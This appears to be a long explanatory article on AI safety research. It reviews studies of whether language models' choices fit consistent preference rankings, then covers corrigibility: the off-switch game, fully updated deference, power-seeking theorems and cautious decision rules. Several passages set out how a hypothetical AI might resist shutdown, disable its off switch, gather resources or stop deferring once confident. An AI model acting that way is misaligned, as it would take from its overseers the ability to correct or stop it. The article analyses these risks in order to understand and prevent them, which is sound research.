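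Chawla and colleagues tested whether models' choices fit a single noisy ranking. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. They measured how far P(A over C) fell short of this requirement, averaged over triples of items, and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which each preference depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. In nearly all cases, the models' shortfalls were larger than those in the simulations. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

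The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and the order fixed, but their size varied widely. The typical excess over the simulations was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. Statistical significance alone is therefore a poor measure of how badly a single ranking fits.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, each with some chance of a random answer. A mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and it helped most with half-lives and the Moral Machine. They summarise each mixture by its effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. On the Moral Machine, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The effective number was almost exactly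 1 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task.

These components need not be goals or values. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective components when comparing city populations, a question with a factual answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranked Denver 41st of 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, ranked it third. Chawla and colleagues attribute such results to "structured confusion" about particular items. Confusion about a moral dilemma may also look like several rankings.

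A mixture also fails to explain some of the violations. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the Moral Machine by about 3.3 points more than the simulations, yet all the weight in the fitted mixture was on one component. Chawla and colleagues point out that correlated noise could produce the same patterns as several components. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four components well but was less accurate with five, so the highest estimates of the number of components are the least certain.

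In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce a model's choices. They gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being, and asked which violation was worse. Six groups of stories, from severe to mild, and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in total. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer as its first word, or token, rather than sampling answers.

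Each set contained 21 pairs, and Wasson and colleagues applied three tests to it. The weakest asks whether all the majority preferences fit one ranking. A stricter test asks whether the model follows one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. The third uses all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles and checks whether any weights on them reproduce the 21 probabilities. (The limit of 2 is enough to settle this for up to five options, but seven options require further conditions.)

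| Test | All 60 sets | GPT-5.2's 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choices fit one ranking | 36 | 10 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 | 6 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 |

Passing the first test in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majority preferences over seven options contain no cycles. The result is also closer to Mazeika and colleagues' figure of under 1% than it first appears, because each set contains 35 triples and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If cycles were independent, a rate of about 1.5% per triple would produce the observed 40% failure rate. But one odd answer can create up to five cycles at once, so the true rate per triple could be higher.

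A model can fail the third test, which checks for mixtures, while following one ranking quite closely. If it chooses A over B and B over C with probability 1, but A over C with probability 0.9, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, and no mixture fits. The failures still show that most of these choices can't be described exactly as draws from a fixed set of rankings.

### Four meanings of "random utility"

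Chawla and colleagues reject random utility models in favor of a mixture of rankings. Wasson and colleagues call such a mixture the "general random utility model", so the two groups disagree less about theory than their wording suggests. The language-model studies use the term in at least four senses.

| Study | What the model assumes | Must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity | Must respect the limit of 2 |
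|---|---|---|---|
| Chawla and colleagues | One score per item, plus independent noise from the same distribution | Yes | Yes |
| *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* | The network's own number for each answer, plus noise from one particular distribution | Yes, if the numbers stay the same across menus | Yes, if the numbers stay the same across menus |
| Mazeika and colleagues | A normally distributed value for each outcome, with its own mean and variance | No | Yes |
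| Wasson and colleagues | Any distribution over rankings without ties | No | Yes |

The model in *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to have noisier values than others, although Chawla and colleagues count it among those that assume one kind of noise for every item. Suppose A, B and C have mean values of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The probability of choosing A over B is then 92%, and that of choosing B over C is 63%, but the probability of choosing A over C is only 74% because C's value varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the mean values form a single ranking. Such a violation therefore isn't enough to reject this model or to establish that an agent has several goals.

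In the paper on economic preferences, random utility is a mathematical description of how a language model picks a word. The network computes a number for each possible word and turns these numbers into probabilities. Adding suitable random noise to each number and picking the word with the largest total gives exactly the same probabilities. This is true of any model and any single question, however inconsistent the model is, so evidence of a stable preference can come only from comparing answers to different questions.

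Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues fit is also a mixture of rankings in the broad sense that Wasson and colleagues tested, and most of the sets in Wasson and colleagues' study failed that test. These two most recent studies used different models and questions, so the failures don't refute the fitted mixtures. However, Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately, while Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over orders and wordings, so a component may partly reflect how a model responds to a certain order or wording.

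### Preferences that come from the question

In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the set of violations in 26 of the 30 cases where they could compare the two orders. Each case combined one model with one group of stories. In one case, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other. The stories were the same in both orders, so these differences can't come from a stable view of which violation is worse.

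Wording also matters, but its effect varies by task. The paper on economic preferences repeated its tests with the question laid out as a compact table and then in more neutral language. For Qwen 3 8B, the share of implied answers that agreed fell from 95.7% to 94.0% with the table and 90.1% with the neutral language. The model still always preferred investments with higher returns and lower risk. Changing the whole task can have a larger effect, as Trhlik and colleagues found when models weighed the same outcomes while writing news articles and school essays.

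An experimenter who used only one order or wording could easily mistake such habits for values. Wasson and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner in which models' survey answers were close to uniform and showed no pattern of traits after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the answer options.

A common remedy is to ask in both orders and average the answers. This cancels a simple tendency to choose the first option, but it can also create structure that was absent from the original answers. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. Gemini's average passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

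Averaging makes the mixture test easier to pass because it pulls probabilities towards the middle, and any three probabilities between ⅓ and ⅔ respect the limit of 2. Averaging can also produce a cycle from two consistent rankings. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fits the ranking A, B, C. In the other set they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits B, C, A. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled the two orders, so their results describe a model's average tendencies better than its answer to any one version of a question.

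### Goals that choices leave undetermined

Even a perfect set of choice probabilities may fit many mixtures. Suppose an agent offered any two of A, B and C picks each half the time. It might be tossing a coin, or it might be drawing with equal odds between the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A, or between B > A > C and C > A > B. All of these give the same pairwise probabilities, so a fitted mixture can't by itself identify an agent's goals.

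An agent can have several goals even if its choices fit a single ranking perfectly, because an agent that averages its goals with fixed weights would pass every test for a single ranking. That ranking would predict the agent's choices among familiar options. But to predict how the agent would respond to something that affected only one of its goals, an experimenter would need to observe choices in which the goals favor different options.

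The timing of an agent's choices can help show whether it commits to one goal for a whole run or redraws its goal along the way, which pairwise percentages don't show. The language-model studies ask for each comparison in a separate question, so they can't distinguish a goal that lasts for a whole conversation from one that the model redraws for each answer. Asking several questions in one conversation would help, but the model might then copy the pattern of its earlier answers. An experimenter would have to vary those answers to distinguish copying from a lasting goal.

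Answering a question also differs from acting, and the choices in these language-model studies had no real consequences. In the paper on economic preferences and the study by Wasson and colleagues, the models had to answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate before answering. Chawla and colleagues say that their rankings describe behaviour "as if" preferences had produced it, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

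Evidence from inside a network can narrow the possibilities. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple predictors, to estimate an outcome's value from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as scores fitted directly to the choices. Information about the ranking is therefore present in the network, but the network may not use it to choose. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter that activity and see whether the choices changed as predicted. Mini and colleagues ran this kind of test when they replaced the signals that tracked the cheese in their maze network.

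## Whether an agent uncertain of its goal lets itself be corrected

If an agent's choices fit more than one goal, the people running it may discover that it is pursuing the wrong one only after they start using it. They will then want to switch it off or change it. An agent that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to stop them. If its goal is to reach a coin, for example, it can't do that once it is switched off.

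Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. The debate about uncertain goals mostly concerns the first condition.

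One proposal is to make the agent uncertain of its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people who know more about it. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives their three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

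### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case with one robot and one human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

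A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. The three options are then worth

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking first is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

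The advantage of deferring shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still defers, but gains only 0.5.

Rob defers to Alice because her decision depends on what she wants. If the off switch instead worked at random, letting the action go ahead with probability *p* whatever its value, deferring would be worth *p* × E[U]. That is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. A robot that regarded the human as a random part of its surroundings would therefore have no reason to defer.

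Real people are neither random nor perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to let the action go ahead when U is slightly higher. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it matters more when the robot is less certain. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do and can't rely on the toddler's judgement, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

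In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Agents that don't listen or don't believe what they hear

According to Neth, an uncertain agent might not defer to people, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn what they really want.

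Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a general result about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. If evidence is free, an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by seeing the evidence before it chooses:

Σₑ P(*e*) × maxₐ E[value of *a* | *e*] ≥ maxₐ E[value of *a*]

On the left, the agent can choose a different action *a* for each possible piece of evidence *e*, while on the right it has to choose one action for all of them. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule.

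Neth points out that some agents would not maximise expected utility, for example because their designers wanted them to pay special attention to bad outcomes. Such an agent can prefer not to know. Suppose it values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A hotel is worth 1 if Alice likes it and −1 if she doesn't, and the agent is 90% sure she will. Booking without asking is worth −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62.

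Now suppose Alice's reply would be wrong 12% of the time. After a "no", the agent would be only 55% sure that she would like the hotel, and it would be too cautious to book. If it listens, it expects to score 1 with probability 0.792, 0 with probability 0.196 and −1 with probability 0.012. It values this at −1 + 0.988² + 0.792² = 0.60, so it would rather not hear the reply, even for free. The reply could mislead it, since there is a 10.8% chance that Alice would like the hotel but a false "no" would stop the agent from booking.

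An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly can also have reason to refuse free evidence. Neth expects this of realistic agents, because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation and any physical system can malfunction.

The second objection applies even if the agent meets all of Good's conditions. Suppose Alice's reply is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. A wrong reply means missing a good hotel or booking a bad one, and either way it costs the absolute value of U. Deferring is then worth

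E[max(U, 0)] − ε × E[|U|]

If the range is −10 to 90, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε. This falls below 40 when the error rate ε exceeds about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking. If the range is −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob asks unless the error rate exceeds about 31%. A confident agent will therefore defer only to very reliable people.

With the narrower margin and an error rate of 2%, Rob would be willing to listen to Alice but would ignore her reply. After a "no", it would still put the chance that she would like the hotel at 16%. On average, she would gain 45 if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking would still be worth about 2.8. By Good's theorem, Rob loses nothing by listening. But deferring also means giving up the option of booking after a "no", which the theorem doesn't cover.

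Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask, given what it believes, if its prior is reasonable. But the point of making Rob uncertain was to avoid having to specify exactly what people want, and specifying a good prior may be just as hard. Rare failures can also be serious if the action is irreversible. For example, Rob might be confident enough to carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

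### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is an important limitation. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, uses this possibility to argue against relying on uncertainty for corrigibility.

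In its example, an AI gives a probability of one third to each of three goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The AI believes that people tend to act in ways that serve the correct goal fairly well. It begins to pursue U₁, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and concludes that U₁ is wrong. U₂ and U₃ now have a probability of one half each. The AI has five options:

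1. Continue to pursue U₁.
2. Switch to U₂.
3. Switch to U₃.
4. Pursue the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue what they want.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the AI can score 1 on either remaining goal by neglecting the other, or 0.5 on both. Options 2, 3 and 4 are then worth 0.5 each. If people would score 0.7 on the correct goal without the AI, shutting down is better, even though the AI is more capable than they are. Shutting down would not be better if the AI had a good enough compromise between the two goals. For instance, if U₂ rewards making paperclips and U₃ rewards making staples, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples would probably score higher on average than anything people would do.

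But the AI may have a sixth option, which is to avoid being shut down, find out which goal is correct, and then pursue it. If this would score 0.95, it beats shutting down. The AI can learn from the same human behaviour that gave it a reason to defer. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that it should shut down because only they know the colour. The AI asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips.

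The AI is willing to defer only because it expects people to act differently depending on which goal is correct, which means it can learn about the goal by watching them. If designers tried to remove the sixth option by making the AI believe that it can't learn this way, they would also remove its reason to defer.

Uncertainty about its goal doesn't make an AI accept correction either if nothing can resolve that uncertainty. When the AI no longer expects any evidence about its goal, its probabilities stop changing, and it behaves like an agent that averages over goals with fixed weights. Such an agent in effect has a single goal, which it will protect like any other. It also has a reason to resist changes to how it learns about goals, because a different method could lead to a different goal.

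### Whether the agent's final goal is right

Defenders of assistance games reply that resisting shutdown is a problem only if the AI is mistaken. If the true human goal is among its hypotheses and its beliefs are accurate, then when it concludes that shutting down would be bad for people, it is right, and they should want it to refuse. A more capable AI should also be less likely to reach that conclusion by mistake. On this view, the real difficulties are choosing a prior that includes the true goal, and building AI systems that form accurate beliefs when there is pressure to make them effective instead.

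The response is that corrigibility was supposed to help when designers got the prior wrong. Many researchers doubt that anyone can specify a method of learning human values that would give the right answer even with unlimited data. They wanted an AI that people could still switch off if the method failed, and uncertainty about its goal doesn't provide this once the AI has learned all it can. Uncertainty could still help until then, especially if designers can improve the method as fast as AI systems become more capable. But greater capability wouldn't correct a bad method, because the AI uses that method to judge which beliefs about its goal are mistaken.

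The coin level shows how an agent can misread the people correcting it. Suppose the agent considers only goals C and R, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but the designer wants something else and stops the agent whichever way it goes. The agent assumes that the designer makes a wrong decision with probability ε. When the designer stops it going left, it multiplies the odds of C against R by ε / (1 − ε). When the designer stops it going right, it multiplies them by (1 − ε) / ε. The two updates cancel, so its credences return to 0.6 and 0.4, and it concludes that the designer made exactly one mistake. If it is also learning how reliable the designer is, more objections of this kind will convince it that the designer is wrong half the time, which leaves it no reason to defer.

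Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that an AI which can still learn will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. It should ask even before continuing to observe, unless it is certain that people would allow it. He also argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave no probability to anything better. A slightly wrong goal might be acceptable, since an AI that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still do much better than they could alone.

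Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops learning when it expects no more evidence worth the effort of finding, even if it is still uncertain, and that if it can foresee that point, it will protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from human values. If someone found a rule that worked, the AI would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let people change the rule. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want.

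Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens in the long run. Russell's argument is more convincing for an AI that still has a lot to learn and can learn it only by asking. Yudkowsky's is more convincing for an AI that can predict what it will eventually learn and can prevent people from interfering before then.

### Which weights give a reason to defer

Both sides assume that the agent itself is uncertain and that human behaviour is evidence about its goal. Many agents with a mixture over goals don't meet these conditions. Suppose only the left route is open in the coin level, and it now scores 1 for C and −1 for R. Switching off scores 0 for both. The weights are 0.6 on C and 0.4 on R, and *p* is the probability that the designer lets the agent go ahead.

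| What the weights mean | Value of going left | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credences, when the designer knows the correct goal | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The agent's credences, when the designer's behaviour is unrelated to the correct goal | 0.2 | 0.2*p* |
| Fixed weights | 0.2 | 0.2*p* |
| An observer's credences about a network that in fact pursues only C | 1 | *p* |

Only the agent in the first row has a reason to defer. It expects the designer to let it go left if C is correct and to stop it if R is correct, so it expects deferring to yield a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The agent in the second row is just as uncertain, but the designer can't tell it anything relevant.

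For an agent with fixed weights, going left is worth 0.2 whatever the designer thinks, so the agent loses 0.2 if the designer switches it off. One of its goals may be to satisfy the designer's wishes, but then it defers because of that goal, not because it has several goals.

In the last row, only the observer is uncertain. If researchers can't tell whether training has produced a network that seeks the coin or one that heads for the right-hand end, they can't expect their own uncertainty to make the network cautious. A committed sampler that has drawn C behaves like this network until it draws again.

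*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch game's result applies only to an AI that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem. The paper instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utility functions to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game where the human and the AI may observe different things. In both approaches, designers specify the agent's attitude to correction directly instead of relying on its uncertainty about the rest of its goal.

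The original off-switch game doesn't explain how the agent acquires suitable credences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the agent there never learns the human's preferences, and adds a stage in which machine learning models infer them from the human's choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such stage, so it may produce an agent with one definite goal and no credences to update.

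### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn more about its goal has a reason to avoid irreversible choices in the meantime. If it has to choose a plan now, the most it can expect is the highest average value that any single plan offers. If it can wait until it knows which goal is correct, it can choose the best plan for that goal:

- choosing now: max over plans of E[U(plan)]
- choosing after learning: E[max over plans of U(plan)]

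In the original coin level, the agent expects a value of 0.7 if it acts now and 1 if it first learns which goal is correct. The difference, 0.3, is the most it should give up to ask, or to keep both the coin and the right-hand end within reach until it finds out. If it will never find out, it gains nothing by waiting.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as nearly the same quantity. A state's power is the most value an agent could obtain from that state onwards, averaged over a distribution of goals. The definition leaves out the reward for the state itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and adjusts for discounting. Suppose each place has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one place has a power of 1/2. If it can settle in either of two places, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random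 rewards. With nine places to choose from, its power is 0.9.

In Turner and colleagues' theory, however, an agent doesn't have to be uncertain about its goal to seek power. Each agent pursues one reward function perfectly, and the distribution describes the goals it might have had. Suppose going right offers a copy of every option that going left does, plus some others. For any goal that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching places makes right better. So at least half of the ways of rearranging a goal's rewards must favour right or make the two equally good.

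The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward, and shutdown is one of ten states where it could stay forever. If the ten rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of the ways to assign them to the ten states. For a similar reason, most reward functions give an agent playing Pac-Man a reason not to die immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

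Turner and colleagues caution that some of these rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Their theorems cover only optimal policies and don't show when a power-seeking agent would take power from people.

An agent that is unsure of its goal but expects to learn it values a state by how well it could do from there once it knows the goal, averaged over the goals it might have. It therefore has a direct reason to seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense. Expecting to learn its goal can thus make an agent gather resources as well as defer.

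An agent uncertain of its goal may preserve people's options or its own, depending on what its candidate goals have in common. If they all place a high value on people's control over their own future, the agent will avoid taking that control away while it learns. If the goals place no value on that control, money and computing power will still seem useful for most of them, so the agent has a reason to collect these before learning what to use them for. People's options and the agent's conflict when there is an off switch, because disabling it keeps the agent's options open but takes away people's choice to stop it.

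Suppose that taking some resource would add 0.2 to the agent's score whichever goal is correct, but would subtract 0.5 if people objected. An agent that can't ask takes the resource if it thinks the chance of an objection is below 40%. An agent that can ask, and trusts the answer, does better by asking first. As in the hotel example, an agent stops asking if it is confident enough that people would agree and thinks their answers might be wrong.

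### Whether random goals favour survival and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with a wide range of goals are likely to pursue the same means, including survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail.

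To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. How much Sia wants one possible world is independent of how much it wants another, and on average it wants them all equally. In a one-off choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But Gallow finds that a rational Sia still tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later.

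The last of these tendencies resembles Turner and colleagues' result. Suppose there are ten prizes, and Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow. It takes today's only if it likes that prize best, which has a probability of one in ten. Preserving desires works similarly. If Sia keeps its desires, it can choose either A or B, but if it changes them, it will certainly choose A. That makes three possible outcomes, two of which involve keeping its desires. If Sia is equally likely to want each outcome most, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

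But the option that leads to more choices can be the more dangerous one. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow's agents can care about which choices they made as well as where they end up, whereas the rewards in Turner and colleagues' model depend only on the state.

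Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis only weakly supports predictions of catastrophe. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The random desires are the most questionable part of Gallow's argument. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that this was the place to object, but asked critics which distribution they would use instead. One problem is that an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. If it wants a world with a thousand paperclips, it is likely to want one with a thousand and one, and resources that help it bring about the first will also help it bring about the second.

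Two other philosophical papers accept that power is useful for many goals but doubt how much this predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an agent would accept humanity's disempowerment to gain power. An averaging agent, for example, would count the harm to any of its goals that involved people's welfare. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

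For a trained agent, the relevant distribution over goals is the posterior after training, which is far from random. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle ended the level, so an agent had a reason to avoid obstacles whether it wanted the coin or the right-hand end. An agent uncertain between the two goals would have as much reason to avoid them as one sure of either. If its designers had also used an obstacle to stop it, it would have avoided that obstacle too, unless it had learned to treat being stopped as evidence about its goal.

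## Worst-case and unanimity rules as sources of caution

Having several possible goals does not by itself make an agent careful. Suppose the middle route in the coin level scores only 0.5 for each goal instead of 0.7, and the weights are still 0.6 on C (the coin) and 0.4 on R (the right-hand end). The last column of the table uses regret, the gap between a route's score and the best score any route gets for the same goal.

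| Route | Score for C | Score for R | Weighted average | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averaging agent goes left and accepts a score of 0 for R. An agent that maximises its worst score and one that minimises its largest regret both take the middle route. All three agents have the same mixture over goals, so the caution of the last two comes from their decision rules.

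Neither cautious rule uses the weights. If C had 99% of the weight, going left would have an average value of 0.99, but both cautious agents would still take the middle route, even if it scored only 0.01 for each goal. The middle route would still have a higher worst score than going left (0.01 against 0) and a smaller maximum regret (0.99 against 1).

### Planning for the worst reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a robot that draws a set of reward functions from its posterior and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across that set, rather than planning with the mean reward. If a square of lava may be worth −10 or +10, as before, and each extra step subtracts 1, the robot will take up to nine extra steps to avoid a single square.

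"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. In the simplest version, the robot could tell the types of terrain apart, and it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. A robot that took the designed reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

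Two harder versions gave the robot only a list of 50 numbers for each square. When the designer's reward was a direct function of these numbers, the robot avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward depended on a classifier that was trained to recognize only dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, partly because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

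The robot can look for the worst reward function over the whole path or separately at each step. The per-step method is more pessimistic. If one sampled function penalises lava and another penalises ice, a path that crosses both receives both penalties. The per-step method was also much more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-path method needs a single function in the sample that penalises every dangerous terrain.

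A worst-case rule's choice also depends on where each goal's zero is set, which doesn't affect the choice made by averaging. In the coin level, suppose we score each route relative to going left. Left scores 0 for both goals, while right scores -1 for C and the middle scores -0.5 for C, so the worst-case agent goes left. If we score the routes relative to right instead, the agent goes right, and if we score them relative to the middle, it takes the middle. It always picks the reference route because every alternative is worse for at least one goal.

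The rule therefore makes an agent safe only if the reference point is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the starting position a value of zero, which makes the robot try to stay there when it is very unsure. The rule then works like a veto, because the robot leaves only for a path that scores higher than staying under every sampled reward function. The second compares each path with the other available paths. The third compares paths with the average terrain in training, and it gave the best results, probably because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

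### Regret and rare levels

Regret doesn't depend on where a goal's zero point is, because adding a constant to all of the goal's scores doesn't change the gaps between them, but it still depends on the units. If R's scores are ten times larger, the regret under R is 10 for going left and 5 for taking the middle. The largest regret for going right is 1, under C, so the agent that minimises its largest regret goes right.

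Regret can also help when the designer knows the correct goal but can't be sure that training will teach it. The designer then considers the worst case over levels instead of goals. For example, if the goal is to reach the coin, an agent that heads right will always miss a coin placed elsewhere.

| Policy | Coin at the end (90% of levels) | Coin elsewhere (1%) | Coin out of reach (9%) | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
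|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

The average scores are almost the same, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may produce either policy. Both policies have a worst score of 0 because the coin is unreachable in some levels, so only regret separates them clearly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret can't produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, unlike training that approximately maximises the average score. An agent that can see which level it is in could act optimally in every level, so its largest regret could be as low as zero. If training gets within 0.01 of this, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

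This guarantee covers only the levels that training could have included, and it requires a reward signal that favours the correct goal in all of them. In CoinRun, someone would have to be able to move the coin and still score the agent correctly. The resulting agent goes for the coin and has no need to compromise, because training has removed the ambiguity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the mouse should reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the intended and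 unintended goals called for different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

Ordinary training used a fixed mixture of levels. In the first and third worlds, this share had to be about 10% for the mouse to learn the right goal, while in the second about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods added an adversary, an algorithm that selects levels where the mouse's regret seems high. In the first world, all of these methods succeeded with a share of 1%. The strongest adversary could also edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each. With this adversary, the mouse learnt the right goal in all three worlds at every non-zero share tested.

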